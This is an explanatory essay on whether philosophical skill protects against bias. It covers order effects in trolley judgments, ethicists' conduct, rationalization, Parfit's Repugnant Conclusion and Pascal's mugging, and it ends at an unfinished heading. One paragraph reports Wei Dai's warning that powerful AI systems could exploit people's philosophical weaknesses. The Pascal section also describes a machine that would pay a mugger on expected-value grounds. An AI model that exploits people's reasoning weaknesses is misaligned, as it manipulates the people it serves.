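The same people also chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would kill 800 people if nothing were done. One would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants saw the outcomes described as lives saved, and others saw them described as deaths. In the pooled results for this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 79% when it was about deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

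The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these choices could be reasonable if people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem people saw as on the first, but their choices on the second moved towards an even split.

### Later tests of philosophers

The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) that later studies have confirmed the order effects. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's results were slightly more favorable to ethicists. They tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases and found that some affected the ethicists too, but in some cases less than they affected laypeople.

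Irrelevant influences also appear outside ethics. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested participants' knowledge of the free will debate and found that extraversion still predicted the judgments of those who scored well. In an experiment described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing inferences that a word usually suggests but the context rules out. But they were no less prone to the bias that this skill seems best suited to prevent.

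Some of this research now looks doubtful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers' moral judgments. Joshua Knobe, writing on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, argues that such subtle cues do not radically shift moral judgments, though he thinks framing effects are real.

### From unstable verdicts to unstable principles

At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, participants gave their view of the doctrine of the double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why one may flip the switch but not push the man. Pushing him uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue.

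In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push before Switch. The order of the drunk-driving cases seemed to add to the effect. When the trolley and drunk-driving pairs both came in the order that encourages people to treat the cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, and when both came in the opposite order, 28% did. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

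This matters more than the first effect because an unstable verdict does limited harm if the reasoner has a stable principle to correct it with. Reflective equilibrium relies on principles for some of that correction. But these philosophers seem to have reached a verdict influenced by the order of the cases and then chosen a principle that fitted it. People also appeal to that principle, double effect, outside trolley problems, such as when they discuss bombing a military target near civilians or giving a dying patient painkillers that may shorten life.

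Training may even have made this second effect possible. The order of the cases did not affect non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't see the connection. Order did affect their answers about a different principle, on acts and omissions, but not the philosophers' answers.

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that looking for the principle behind one's verdicts is a respectable way of doing ethics, and some philosophers think it is the only way. Schwitzgebel agreed that someone might find a true principle this way, but he complained that the philosophers' choice of principle depended on something they would not accept as a reason.

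The more important finding is less well supported. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original effect. For the sample as a whole, the margin of error rules out an effect as large as the original 16 points. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of the first study, too few to determine whether the changes in design explain the different result.

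One related result did match the prediction. Philosophers who had read about the trapdoor were more likely than those who had read about the push to say that harming someone face to face is *better* than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). But this difference came from changing which case they read, not the order, and it was one of several tests.

### How ethicists behave

If moral reasoning improves moral judgment, some of the improvement might show in how ethicists live. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) summarises a series of studies that looked for this effect. In the best known, which covered 32 academic libraries, 8.5% of the specialist ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of similar books in other areas of philosophy. The catalogues don't show who took the books,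 and students may have taken some of them.

Other measures showed little difference. Ethicists voted about as often as other professors, though political scientists voted 10–15% more. Ethicists answered 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, against 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other departments. About three-quarters of both ethicists and other philosophers paid the registration fee at conferences where nobody enforced it.

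At a philosophy conference, 36% of respondents said that ethicists behave better than other philosophers, 44% said they behave about the same, and 19% said they behave worse. Most of the ethicists' advantage in these ratings came from respondents who worked in ethics.

Eating meat is a better test because many ethicists have thought hard about it and know what their conclusion requires. In a survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

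The results for charitable giving were similar. Ethicists favored larger donations by professors than the other groups did. But among respondents who gave anything, ethicists reported giving an average of 3.7% of their income, about the same as non-philosophers (3.6%) and more than other philosophers (2.6%). The researchers also offered to donate $10 to charity for each completed survey, which made a clear difference only to the philosophers who were not ethicists.

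Johannes Wagner and Philipp Schönegger repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception. Ethicists were more disapproving of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

None of these studies followed people before and after they studied ethics, so perhaps ethicists would have behaved worse without that training. The studies also measure conduct, and someone with good moral judgment can still behave badly.

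Experiments with students are better evidence that argument can change behaviour. In a study published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in philosophy classes to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Among students whose campus food receipts the researchers could check, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. A follow-up study also found a fall. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later ran a contest for written arguments for giving to charity. Readers of the winning argument offered to donate an average of $3.98 of a possible $10 bonus, compared with $2.58 for people who read something unrelated.

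These results are compatible with the studies of ethicists if moral reflection changes behaviour only on the specific topic someone has been thinking about. Rust and Schwitzgebel offer this as one possible explanation and have a little evidence for it: audiences at sessions on environmental ethics left litter at a rate of 3.0%, compared with 11.9% at other sessions. But the student experiments show only that arguments can influence people, and a bad argument might have influenced them just as much.

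### Whether training increases rationalization

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that philosophical training does not protect against rationalization and may increase it. In their main example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill instead of $1 in change. She justifies keeping it by telling herself that anyone so careless shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that some of his papers last week were wet. Two questions help identify such cases: would Dana keep her conclusion without these reasons, and would she find them good enough if she didn't want to keep the money?

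Philosophers have more tools for rationalizing than Dana does. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that an ethicist who wanted to steal a library book could find a justification in half a dozen ethical theories. They cite Kahan's work on motivated reasoning, but most attempts to repeat his numeracy experiment have not found that greater ability increases bias. The experiment on double effect would be more direct evidence, but it has not replicated.

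Studies of ethicists' conduct also count against a strong version of the claim. If ethicists were especially good at fitting their principles to their habits, their stated views should match their behaviour more closely than other professors' do. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that they did not. Many ethicists condemned eating red meat and ate it anyway, though they could have used their skills to defend it.

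Philosophical questions also leave much room for doubt. An argument may depend on a dozen judgments about what is plausible, which objections are serious and which authorities to trust, and a preference can tilt each of them a little. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest in a post that these small biases can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced, but a preference leads someone to multiply the odds by 1.2 at each of ten steps. They will end with odds of about 6 to 1, or 86% confidence, although no single step looks unreasonable.

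It is plausible that more thinking gives bias more chances to enter, but the only test so far is weak. If that were its only effect, participants who reflected for longer should have shown larger order effects, but theirs were no larger or smaller. The test is weak because a minute of extra thought is a poor substitute for the months a philosopher spends on a paper. A longer argument also gives its author and readers more chances to find a mistake.

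The third danger is confidence. Because of the bias blind spot, people who check their own thinking for bias usually find none, and they may then trust their conclusions more. The 2015 study partly supports this. Only 3% of the non-philosophers claimed to know the trolley problem and have a stable opinion about it, compared with 40% of the philosophers, but the order of the cases changed the philosophers' verdicts just as much. Their training seems to have led many of them to believe they had stable opinions without making their answers more stable.

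Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not claim that all philosophy is rationalization. They point out that some people have accepted Singer's argument for giving most of their wealth to charity, although few can have wanted its conclusion to be true. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that training fails to protect philosophers than for the claim that it makes them worse.

### Three replies

Several philosophers defended their profession in the comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophers: Disappointingly Normal*. David Wallace argued that philosophical skill works slowly, so its failure to improve quick verdicts is no great surprise. He would be much more alarmed if the order of the cases still mattered after people had thought for two days and written 2,000 words defending their answer. Matt Weiner, who took part in one of the studies, thought the right answer depended on details that the cases left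 out, and he had no way to say so on the rating scale.

There is some evidence for the slow skill that Wallace describes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did unusually well on problems like the bat-and-ball problem, and philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence, not just at producing arguments. But quick verdicts also serve as premises in slow arguments. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has wondered whether his colleagues accept diverting the trolley in certain complicated cases, in which the side track loops back, only because they first met those cases alongside Switch. When he taught a similar case after a version of Push, most of the students who voted thought it wrong to divert the trolley. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order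 of the cases and the author's conclusions.

Wallace also argued that philosophy as a discipline can be more rational than individual philosophers, because colleagues and reviewers criticise each other's work. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that a community may even benefit from stubborn advocates of unpopular views. But criticism works less well on a rationalizer, who will only look for another reason when someone refutes the first. It also works badly if most of the critics share a bias, as they may have in Germany in the 1930s, when many philosophers joined the Nazi Party. Random influences such as the order of two cases should tend to cancel out across a profession, so Wallace's reply is strongest against the effects these experiments measured.

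Cushman himself defends rationalization in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). His example is a baby who crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct. The baby has no belief that heights are dangerous, but can form one by asking, in effect, what belief would have made sense of pulling back. The explanation is false, since no belief caused the movement, but the new belief is true and will be useful later. Instincts, habits and social norms often contain information that a person has never put into words, and rationalization makes it available for reasoning. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes goes wrong, and claims only that it is useful on average.

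His theory is mainly about actions, but one can extend it to moral verdicts. A strong reluctance to push a man off a bridge may reflect long human experience of what happens when people feel free to attack each other, and a philosopher who finds a principle to fit that reluctance may be preserving something valuable. The theory can't defend a verdict that depends on which case came first, because the order of a questionnaire doesn't reflect any such experience. Street's argument about evolution also implies that an instinct that helped our ancestors survive may be a good guide to physical danger but not to ethics.

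## Following an argument to a repugnant conclusion: reflection as a search for weak spots in moral intuition

Philosophers rated the trolley cases within minutes, but they have had more than forty years to examine an argument that Derek Parfit published in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, we can imagine a much larger population that would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion because he found it unacceptable, and many philosophers agree with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes his search for a "Theory X" that would avoid it without implying something equally bad, which by his own account he did not find.

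The repugnant conclusion follows directly from the view that the best world is the one with the greatest total welfare. But people who reject that view can still reach the conclusion by steps that each look acceptable.

### Two steps, repeated

Suppose every life has a number for its welfare, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The starting population is 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 100.

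Now add 10 billion people at 10, perhaps on a distant planet, and leave the first group's lives unchanged. The new people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off, so it is hard to see how adding them could make the world worse.

The next step is to compare this world with one in which all 20 billion people live at 60. The worse-off half gain 50 each and the better-off half lose 40 each. Average welfare rises from 55 to 60, total welfare rises too, and inequality disappears, so the levelled world seems better. Parfit used the same reasoning in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, a 1986 essay reprinted in a 2004 collection.

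If both steps are right, 20 billion people at 60 are better than 10 billion at 100. The same steps can then be repeated by adding 20 billion people at 6 and leveling all 40 billion to 36. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared welfare level by 40%.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 billion | 60 | 1,200 |
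| 2 | 40 billion | 36 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 320 billion | 7.8 | 2,488 |
| 10 | 10.24 trillion | 0.6 | 6,192 |

Most people accept some exchange of quality for quantity. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone thinks our world of 8 billion people is better than a world with one person who is slightly better off than our average. It is difficult to say where such exchanges should stop.

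### What it costs to stop

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, reached the same kind of conclusion with only two comparisons. He starts with a world of a million people at welfare level 100. In the second world, the same million are at 101, and another 99 million people live at 1. Everyone in the first world would prefer the second, and the 99 million would rather have their lives than not exist. In the third world, all 100 million people live at 3. Compared with the second world, the third has higher average welfare (3 rather than 2), higher total welfare and perfect equality.

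The conclusion that the third world is better than the first also requires transitivity, which means that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Huemer defends it with a standard argument about money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap A for C, pay again to swap C for B, and pay a third time to get A back, so a trader could repeat the cycle and take their money indefinitely.

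Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject addition, levelling or transitivity. Philosophers have built theories that reject each of these premises. The table lists one unwelcome result of each theory and uses Huemer's classification of the premises.

| Theory | What it rejects | An unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Only average welfare matters | Addition | In a world of 1,000 people at 100, adding one person at −10 is better than adding 100 people at 50 |
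| A life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level, such as 10, and makes it worse if below | Addition | 13 million people at 1 are worse than a million tormented people at −100 |
| Each extra good life adds less value than the one before (in Ng's and Hurka's versions) | Addition | The number of ancient Egyptians affects how much reason people have to have children today |
| No amount of lesser goods makes up for losing the best things in life | Levelling | Letting a few people hear Mozart may matter more than feeding millions |
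| An outcome is better only if it is better for someone who would exist anyway | Transitivity | A small gain for existing people justifies creating ten billion people in constant agony |
| "Better than" can go round in a circle | Transitivity | Every option may be worse than some other, so no choice is right |

Parfit preferred the fourth theory, though he sometimes found it crazy. He imagined a world that loses Mozart's music first, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" remain. But Haydn's music is only slightly worse than Mozart's, so it is hard to explain why no amount of Haydn could make up for losing Mozart.

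The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no theory of population ethics can meet a set of conditions that nearly everyone accepts, so even a cleverer philosopher will not find one that does. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* gives as an example the condition that it is better to create happy people than unhappy ones. These proofs partly fit the protection hypothesis, because intelligence exposed a contradiction in what people believe, but logic does not determine which belief to give up.

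Parfit demanded that anyone who wants to reject the first step, adding the 10 billion people, judge it without considering the rest of the argument (quoted in Rocché, *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*). If the addition looks harmless until we learn where it leads, then by this rule we have not found anything wrong with it. Reflective equilibrium has no such rule, so a person who uses it may reject the addition because of where it leads.

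### Twenty steps at 95%

Ten rounds of Parfit's argument contain twenty steps. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each, and their doubts are independent, so that learning that one step is sound tells them nothing about the others. The probability that all twenty are sound is then

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This person can find every step convincing and still think that at least one is probably wrong.

The calculation weakens Parfit's argument less than it seems to, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who accepts the first addition has much the same reason to accept the other nine. If the ten additions are either all correct or all wrong, and the same is true of the ten levellings, the probability that every step is correct rises to 0.95², or about 90%. Huemer's version has only three premises, which give 86% if they are independent and each has a probability of 95%. Some people might accept the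 steps at high levels of welfare and doubt them near zero, as Parfit's worry about Mozart suggests, but then they need to explain what changes as welfare falls.

Independent doubts are more common in arguments that draw on many subjects. The Webbs' case for Soviet planning depended on claims about factory returns, the knowledge of planners, the motives of workers and the honesty of officials. An expert could be right about any one of these and still have little reason to be confident in the whole argument.

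### Choosing the most convincing argument

A more general reason to be careful with clever arguments is that a reasoner who thinks of many and keeps the most convincing one is selecting partly for soundness, but also for flaws that their intuition misses. The more arguments they try, the more likely they are to find one that exploits a weak spot in their intuition. Population ethics is a likely place for weak spots, because human moral intuitions developed among small groups of real people and are now used to compare imaginary populations of trillions.

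A simple model illustrates the effect, although its numbers are invented. Suppose that the true soundness of arguments follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reasoner sees only judged soundness, which is true soundness plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. On average, then,

true soundness = judged soundness / (1 + *s*²)

The table shows what happens when the reasoner picks the argument that looks best.

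| Standard deviation of the error | Arguments considered | How sound the best one looks | How sound it is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

When judgment is poor, considering a hundred times as many arguments improves the chosen argument by only 0.4. Reducing the error from 3 to 1 improves it by 1.0 with no additional arguments. A reasoner whose error stayed at 3 would have to consider roughly 50 million arguments to do as well.

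In this model, more arguments make the choice slightly better but make it look much better, so a reasoner who trusts appearances becomes more overconfident as the search grows. Decision analysts call a similar effect the optimizer's curse: the option with the highest estimated value usually turns out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. A reasoner who knew that the error in the model was 3 could correct for it by dividing the apparent value by ten, but people who show the bias blind spot are unlikely to correct enough for their own errors.

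The results are worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the error usually has a standard deviation of 1, but one argument in 1,000 exploits a blind spot and looks 20 points better than it should. The best-looking of 100 arguments is then worth 1.6 on average, while the best-looking of 10,000 is worth only 1.1, because the larger search almost always includes some of these misleading arguments, and they look better than all the others. If errors have no practical limit, the best-looking argument in a large enough search is on average no better than one picked at random.

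People's intuitions about quantities can be very wrong, though nobody has measured how far they misjudge moral arguments. Huemer asks how thick a piece of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be after fifty folds. Most people guess less than 100 feet, he says, but the answer is about 18 million miles, which is more than 900 million times as much.

The model describes one person judging alone. Many critics have wanted Parfit's argument to fail, so they would probably have noticed an ordinary mistake. They would be less likely to notice a flaw in an intuition that nearly everyone shares. Critics also select among theories, and a philosopher who tries many and keeps the one that best avoids the Repugnant Conclusion may be keeping a bad theory with well-hidden faults. Huemer complains that none of these theories has a compelling motivation apart from avoiding this conclusion and similar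 ones.

### Policies of refusing clever arguments

Some writers advise people to protect themselves by sometimes refusing to follow a convincing argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded to a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander thought teaching most people this skill would be a terrible idea.

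As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about planets passing close to the Earth. Velikovsky's argument seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals, and so did the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks and found them equally persuasive. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and they could not all be right. He decided that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should believe the professors.

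He presents this as correct Bayesian reasoning, because an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that its conclusion is true if false arguments are just as persuasive as true ones. Suppose 5% of the surprising claims a person meets are true, and there is a convincing argument for 90% of the true ones.

| Share of false claims that have a convincing argument | Probability that a claim with a convincing argument is true |
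|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% |

The last row is Alexander's case, in which hearing the argument changes nothing. It would also apply to someone who could argue convincingly for almost anything. The better people are at inventing arguments, the less they should be moved by having invented one, unless they have also become better at detecting bad ones.

Alexander applies the policy only where arguments are notoriously deceptive and he knows little about the field. On most questions, he trusts his own reasoning. He admits that the policy has a drawback. People who refuse strange arguments keep whatever beliefs their circle considers normal, which in some circles includes astrology. Only people who take odd ideas seriously can discover that a basic belief is wrong. He compares people who take odd ideas seriously with doctors, who ignore most exciting new studies until reviewers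 have combined many of them, and with terrorists, who are often educated. He speculates that a clever engineer who has never lost an argument has no practice at distrusting one.

He was similarly reluctant about population ethics. According to *Population Ethics Meets Genetic Enhancement*, he suggested that creating people with positive but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. That would block Parfit's first step, which adds people with a welfare of 10 to a population at 100. But he also said he was unsure whether he wanted "to play the philosophy game". The essay calls this stance odd and argues that his proposal has wild implications of its own.

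A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave the example of Pierce Butler, a judge who resisted the clever arguments of his day. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it considered mentally unfit. The eight justices in the majority included Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, two of the most admired legal minds in the country. Butler, a conservative Catholic, was the only dissenter. He gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he saw a flaw in the arguments or simply refused to accept their conclusion. But a Catholic judge with the same caution would probably have kept the laws against homosexuality that Bentham opposed.

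In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed judging styles of argument by how hard it is to misuse them to justify something a person has already decided for other reasons. He calls this difficulty "galaxy brain resistance". He compares it with falsifiability in science, because a style of reasoning that can justify any conclusion gives no support to a particular one. The argument "if I don't take this job, someone worse will" has very little resistance, since it would justify taking almost any job. Buterin recommends holding firm moral rules that override clever reasoning, and avoiding positions in which money or status would reward a particular conclusion. He advises people concerned about AI safety not to work for companies that are speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI.

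Such rules help most when a person can choose them calmly, before being tempted to break them. Choosing them still takes judgment, because a bad rule such as "Always obey the party" is also very hard to argue around.

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, compares philosophy to cryptography in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. Programmers learn not to design their own ciphers, because it is easy to make one that they cannot break but an expert can. Dai thinks philosophers can be overconfident in the same way. Many people firmly hold incompatible philosophical positions, so most of them must be wrong, and each should ask what evidence they have that they are more competent than the rest. This is a good reason to be less confident, but it does not show that people should defer to common opinion, because that is also one of the competing positions.

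Dai has also warned that powerful AI systems could exploit people's philosophical weaknesses or make them worse. A procedure for careful reflection would not automatically prevent this, because somebody must decide which arguments people hear, in what order, and when to stop. The trolley experiments found that order alone can change a professional's judgment. A person who considered every possible moral argument would also encounter every argument that exploits a weak spot. Anyone who wants AI systems to reflect on values will face the same problem.

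### When to revise an intuition

Refusing to follow arguments would have preserved some terrible beliefs. Educated people once felt certain that slavery was natural, that women should not vote and that sex between men deserved punishment. Arguments helped change their minds, though testimony and political pressure did too. Frederick Douglass could tell audiences what slavery had been like for him. Parfit's argument cannot be supported or corrected by that kind of testimony, because no one can report from a world of 10 trillion people whether a life at 0.6 is worth living.

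The origins of an intuition may also give little reason to trust it. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered moral dilemmas. Cases of close, personal harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than cases such as diverting a trolley. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that our ancestors could push one another but had no switches to pull, so people evolved a strong reaction only to the first kind of killing. He thought this difference had no moral importance. The same doubt applies to the intuitions behind Singer's own principles unless, as he later argued, natural selection did not produce them.

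Huemer offers more specific reasons to distrust the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. We may imagine living in each world and prefer the one where we would be happier. We cannot picture the difference between a million people and a billion. We underestimate how much small amounts add up. In one study, for example, people were more willing to wear seat belts when told the lifetime risk of injury than when told the risk for a single trip. We may also mistake a life barely worth living for one not worth living.

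These plausible biases would all make the larger population look worse than it is. But a capable critic could find similar explanations for why the premises seem true. For example, the first addition may look harmless because we imagine ourselves among the original people, who lose nothing. A reasoner who is good at explaining away intuitions can dismiss whichever one conflicts with their argument.

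Huemer therefore uses five tests together. An intuition is a better candidate for revision if it conflicts with other firm, widely shared intuitions, if some bias would explain it, if several independent arguments count against it, if neither theory nor other intuitions support it, and if the opposite view has a natural explanation. He accepts that people may sometimes reject an argument without finding its flaw. We know that things move, for example, even if we can't answer Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. But we can see things move, whereas no observation supports the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion.

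To meet the third test, Huemer adds further arguments for the conclusion. In one, a couple with two children ask a friend whether to have a third. The child would have a good life but would make the parents slightly worse off. The friend advises against it, which sounds reasonable. Twenty years later, the friend tells the family it would have been better if their third child, Sally, had never been born. This sounds outrageous, though nothing unexpected has happened. Huemer thinks the second reaction is correct, and that people neglect Sally's interests before she exists because it is hard to sympathise with someone who isn't there. Another argument starts from the claim that a benefit is worth as much when it goes to a new person as when it extends an existing person's life. Both arguments are less independent than they appear, because they rely on the idea that creating a good life makes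 the world better, which many opponents reject.

Twenty-nine researchers, most of them philosophers and economists, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion, and they disagreed about why avoiding it is unnecessary. Some distrust the intuition for the reasons Huemer gives, and some think "a life worth living" is too unclear for anyone to judge the case. Because the signatories chose to sign, the statement shows that well-informed people can doubt the intuition, but not how many of their colleagues do.

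Zuber and colleagues also point out that Parfit changed his mind about his method. In a paper published in 2017, after his death, he called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. That is different from accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and Zuber and colleagues concede that he might never have agreed with them.

They also argue that even the theories people use to escape the conclusion have similar results. Suppose 100 trillion people already exist, all with a welfare of zero. If only average welfare matters, as one theory holds, adding 2 trillion people at 1 is better than adding 10 billion people at 100, because it raises the average about twice as much.

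The choice between such theories may matter little in practice. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, reject the common worry that governments cannot make confident policy until philosophers settle the central questions of population ethics. The enormous population in Parfit's conclusion could probably never exist, and theories that disagree about it may recommend the same policies in every real decision. People can therefore accept or doubt Parfit's argument without much risk to anyone. The justices in *Buck v. Bell*, however, were deciding about a real person, Carrie Buck, whom doctors in Virginia sterilised later that year.

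## Pascal's mugging: whether better expected-value reasoners are easier to exploit

People who accept Parfit's argument only change their minds about imaginary populations, but a similar kind of argument could lose them money. On a standard view in economics and philosophy, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises so much in return that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to be worth more than the wallet's contents. A person who applies expected value carefully may therefore pay a stranger whom someone unfamiliar with the idea would walk away from.

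Pascal's mugging is named after the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should live as if God exists, because they lose little if they are wrong and gain heaven if they are right. Many objections to his wager concern its infinite reward. The mugger avoids these objections by offering only finite rewards.

### Two muggers

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is far larger still.

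Yudkowsky worried about machines that use something like Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A story about magic powers needs a long program, so its probability is tiny. But a short program can define 3↑↑↑↑3, so the threat is nowhere near as improbable as the number is large. Yudkowsky expected people to dismiss the threat, but a machine would act on the calculation unless its designers had given it a reason not to. He had no satisfactory solution, and wrote that he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

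*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Pascal, who maximises expected utility, thinks 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The mugger claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal's credence, or degree of belief, that the man has these powers is one in a quadrillion, and his credence that the man both has them and will keep any promise he makes is one in 10 quadrillion.

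Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would therefore be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain

1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

### When some promise always wins

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists a similar offer. He thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay 100 livres for the 10 in his wallet. When the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal answers that repayment is now much less likely, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. He loses this defence when the mugger asks how likely he is to keep a promise, however extravagant, and Pascal gives a single number.

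Suppose *p*(*V*) is the listener's credence that the mugger will deliver *V* happy days. Handing over a wallet worth one happy day has a positive expected value if *p*(*V*) × *V* is greater than 1. Whether this holds for large promises depends on how fast *p*(*V*) falls as *V* grows.

| Credence in a promise of *V* days | Expected days | Smallest promise that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ for every promise | 10⁻¹⁶ × *V* | Just over 10¹⁶ days |
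| 10⁻¹⁶ / √*V* | 10⁻¹⁶ × √*V* | Just over 10³² days |
| 10⁻¹⁶ / *V* | 10⁻¹⁶ | None |

Pascal's final answer puts him in the top row. Being more sceptical does not protect him, because the mugger can offset a lower credence by promising more. He is safe only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Under Solomonoff induction it falls more slowly, because a few extra bits of description can specify a vastly larger number, while each extra bit only halves the credence.

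A common reply is that the promises cancel out. Perhaps some other being will reward Pascal equally for keeping his wallet, or perhaps the stranger will kill the 3↑↑↑↑3 people only if he gets the five dollars. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post answered that people do what they say more often than chance, so the two possibilities are not equally likely. With so many lives at stake, even a minute difference in probability would determine which choice has the higher expected value.

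### Bankman-Fried's bet

A person can reach the same position without a mugger by repeatedly taking a fairly good bet. In a 2022 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would play and keep playing, under some conditions, such as that the new world must not interact with the old one. Cowen suggested that this would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

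Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in 10³⁰ |

After 100 rounds, the expected value is 7.2 Earths because there is a tiny chance of ending up with about 10³⁰ Earths. Professional gamblers avoid such bets by staking only part of what they have. At these odds, a gambler who wanted the fastest long-run growth would stake 2% of their total each round.

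FTX collapsed later that year, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. His former colleague Caroline Ellison testified at the trial that he had said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if winning made the world more than twice as good. Many people commit fraud without a theory to justify it, so his conviction doesn't show that expected-value reasoning caused the fraud. The interview is better evidence that a clever and numerate person can see exactly where the argument leads and still accept it.

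### Reckless or timid

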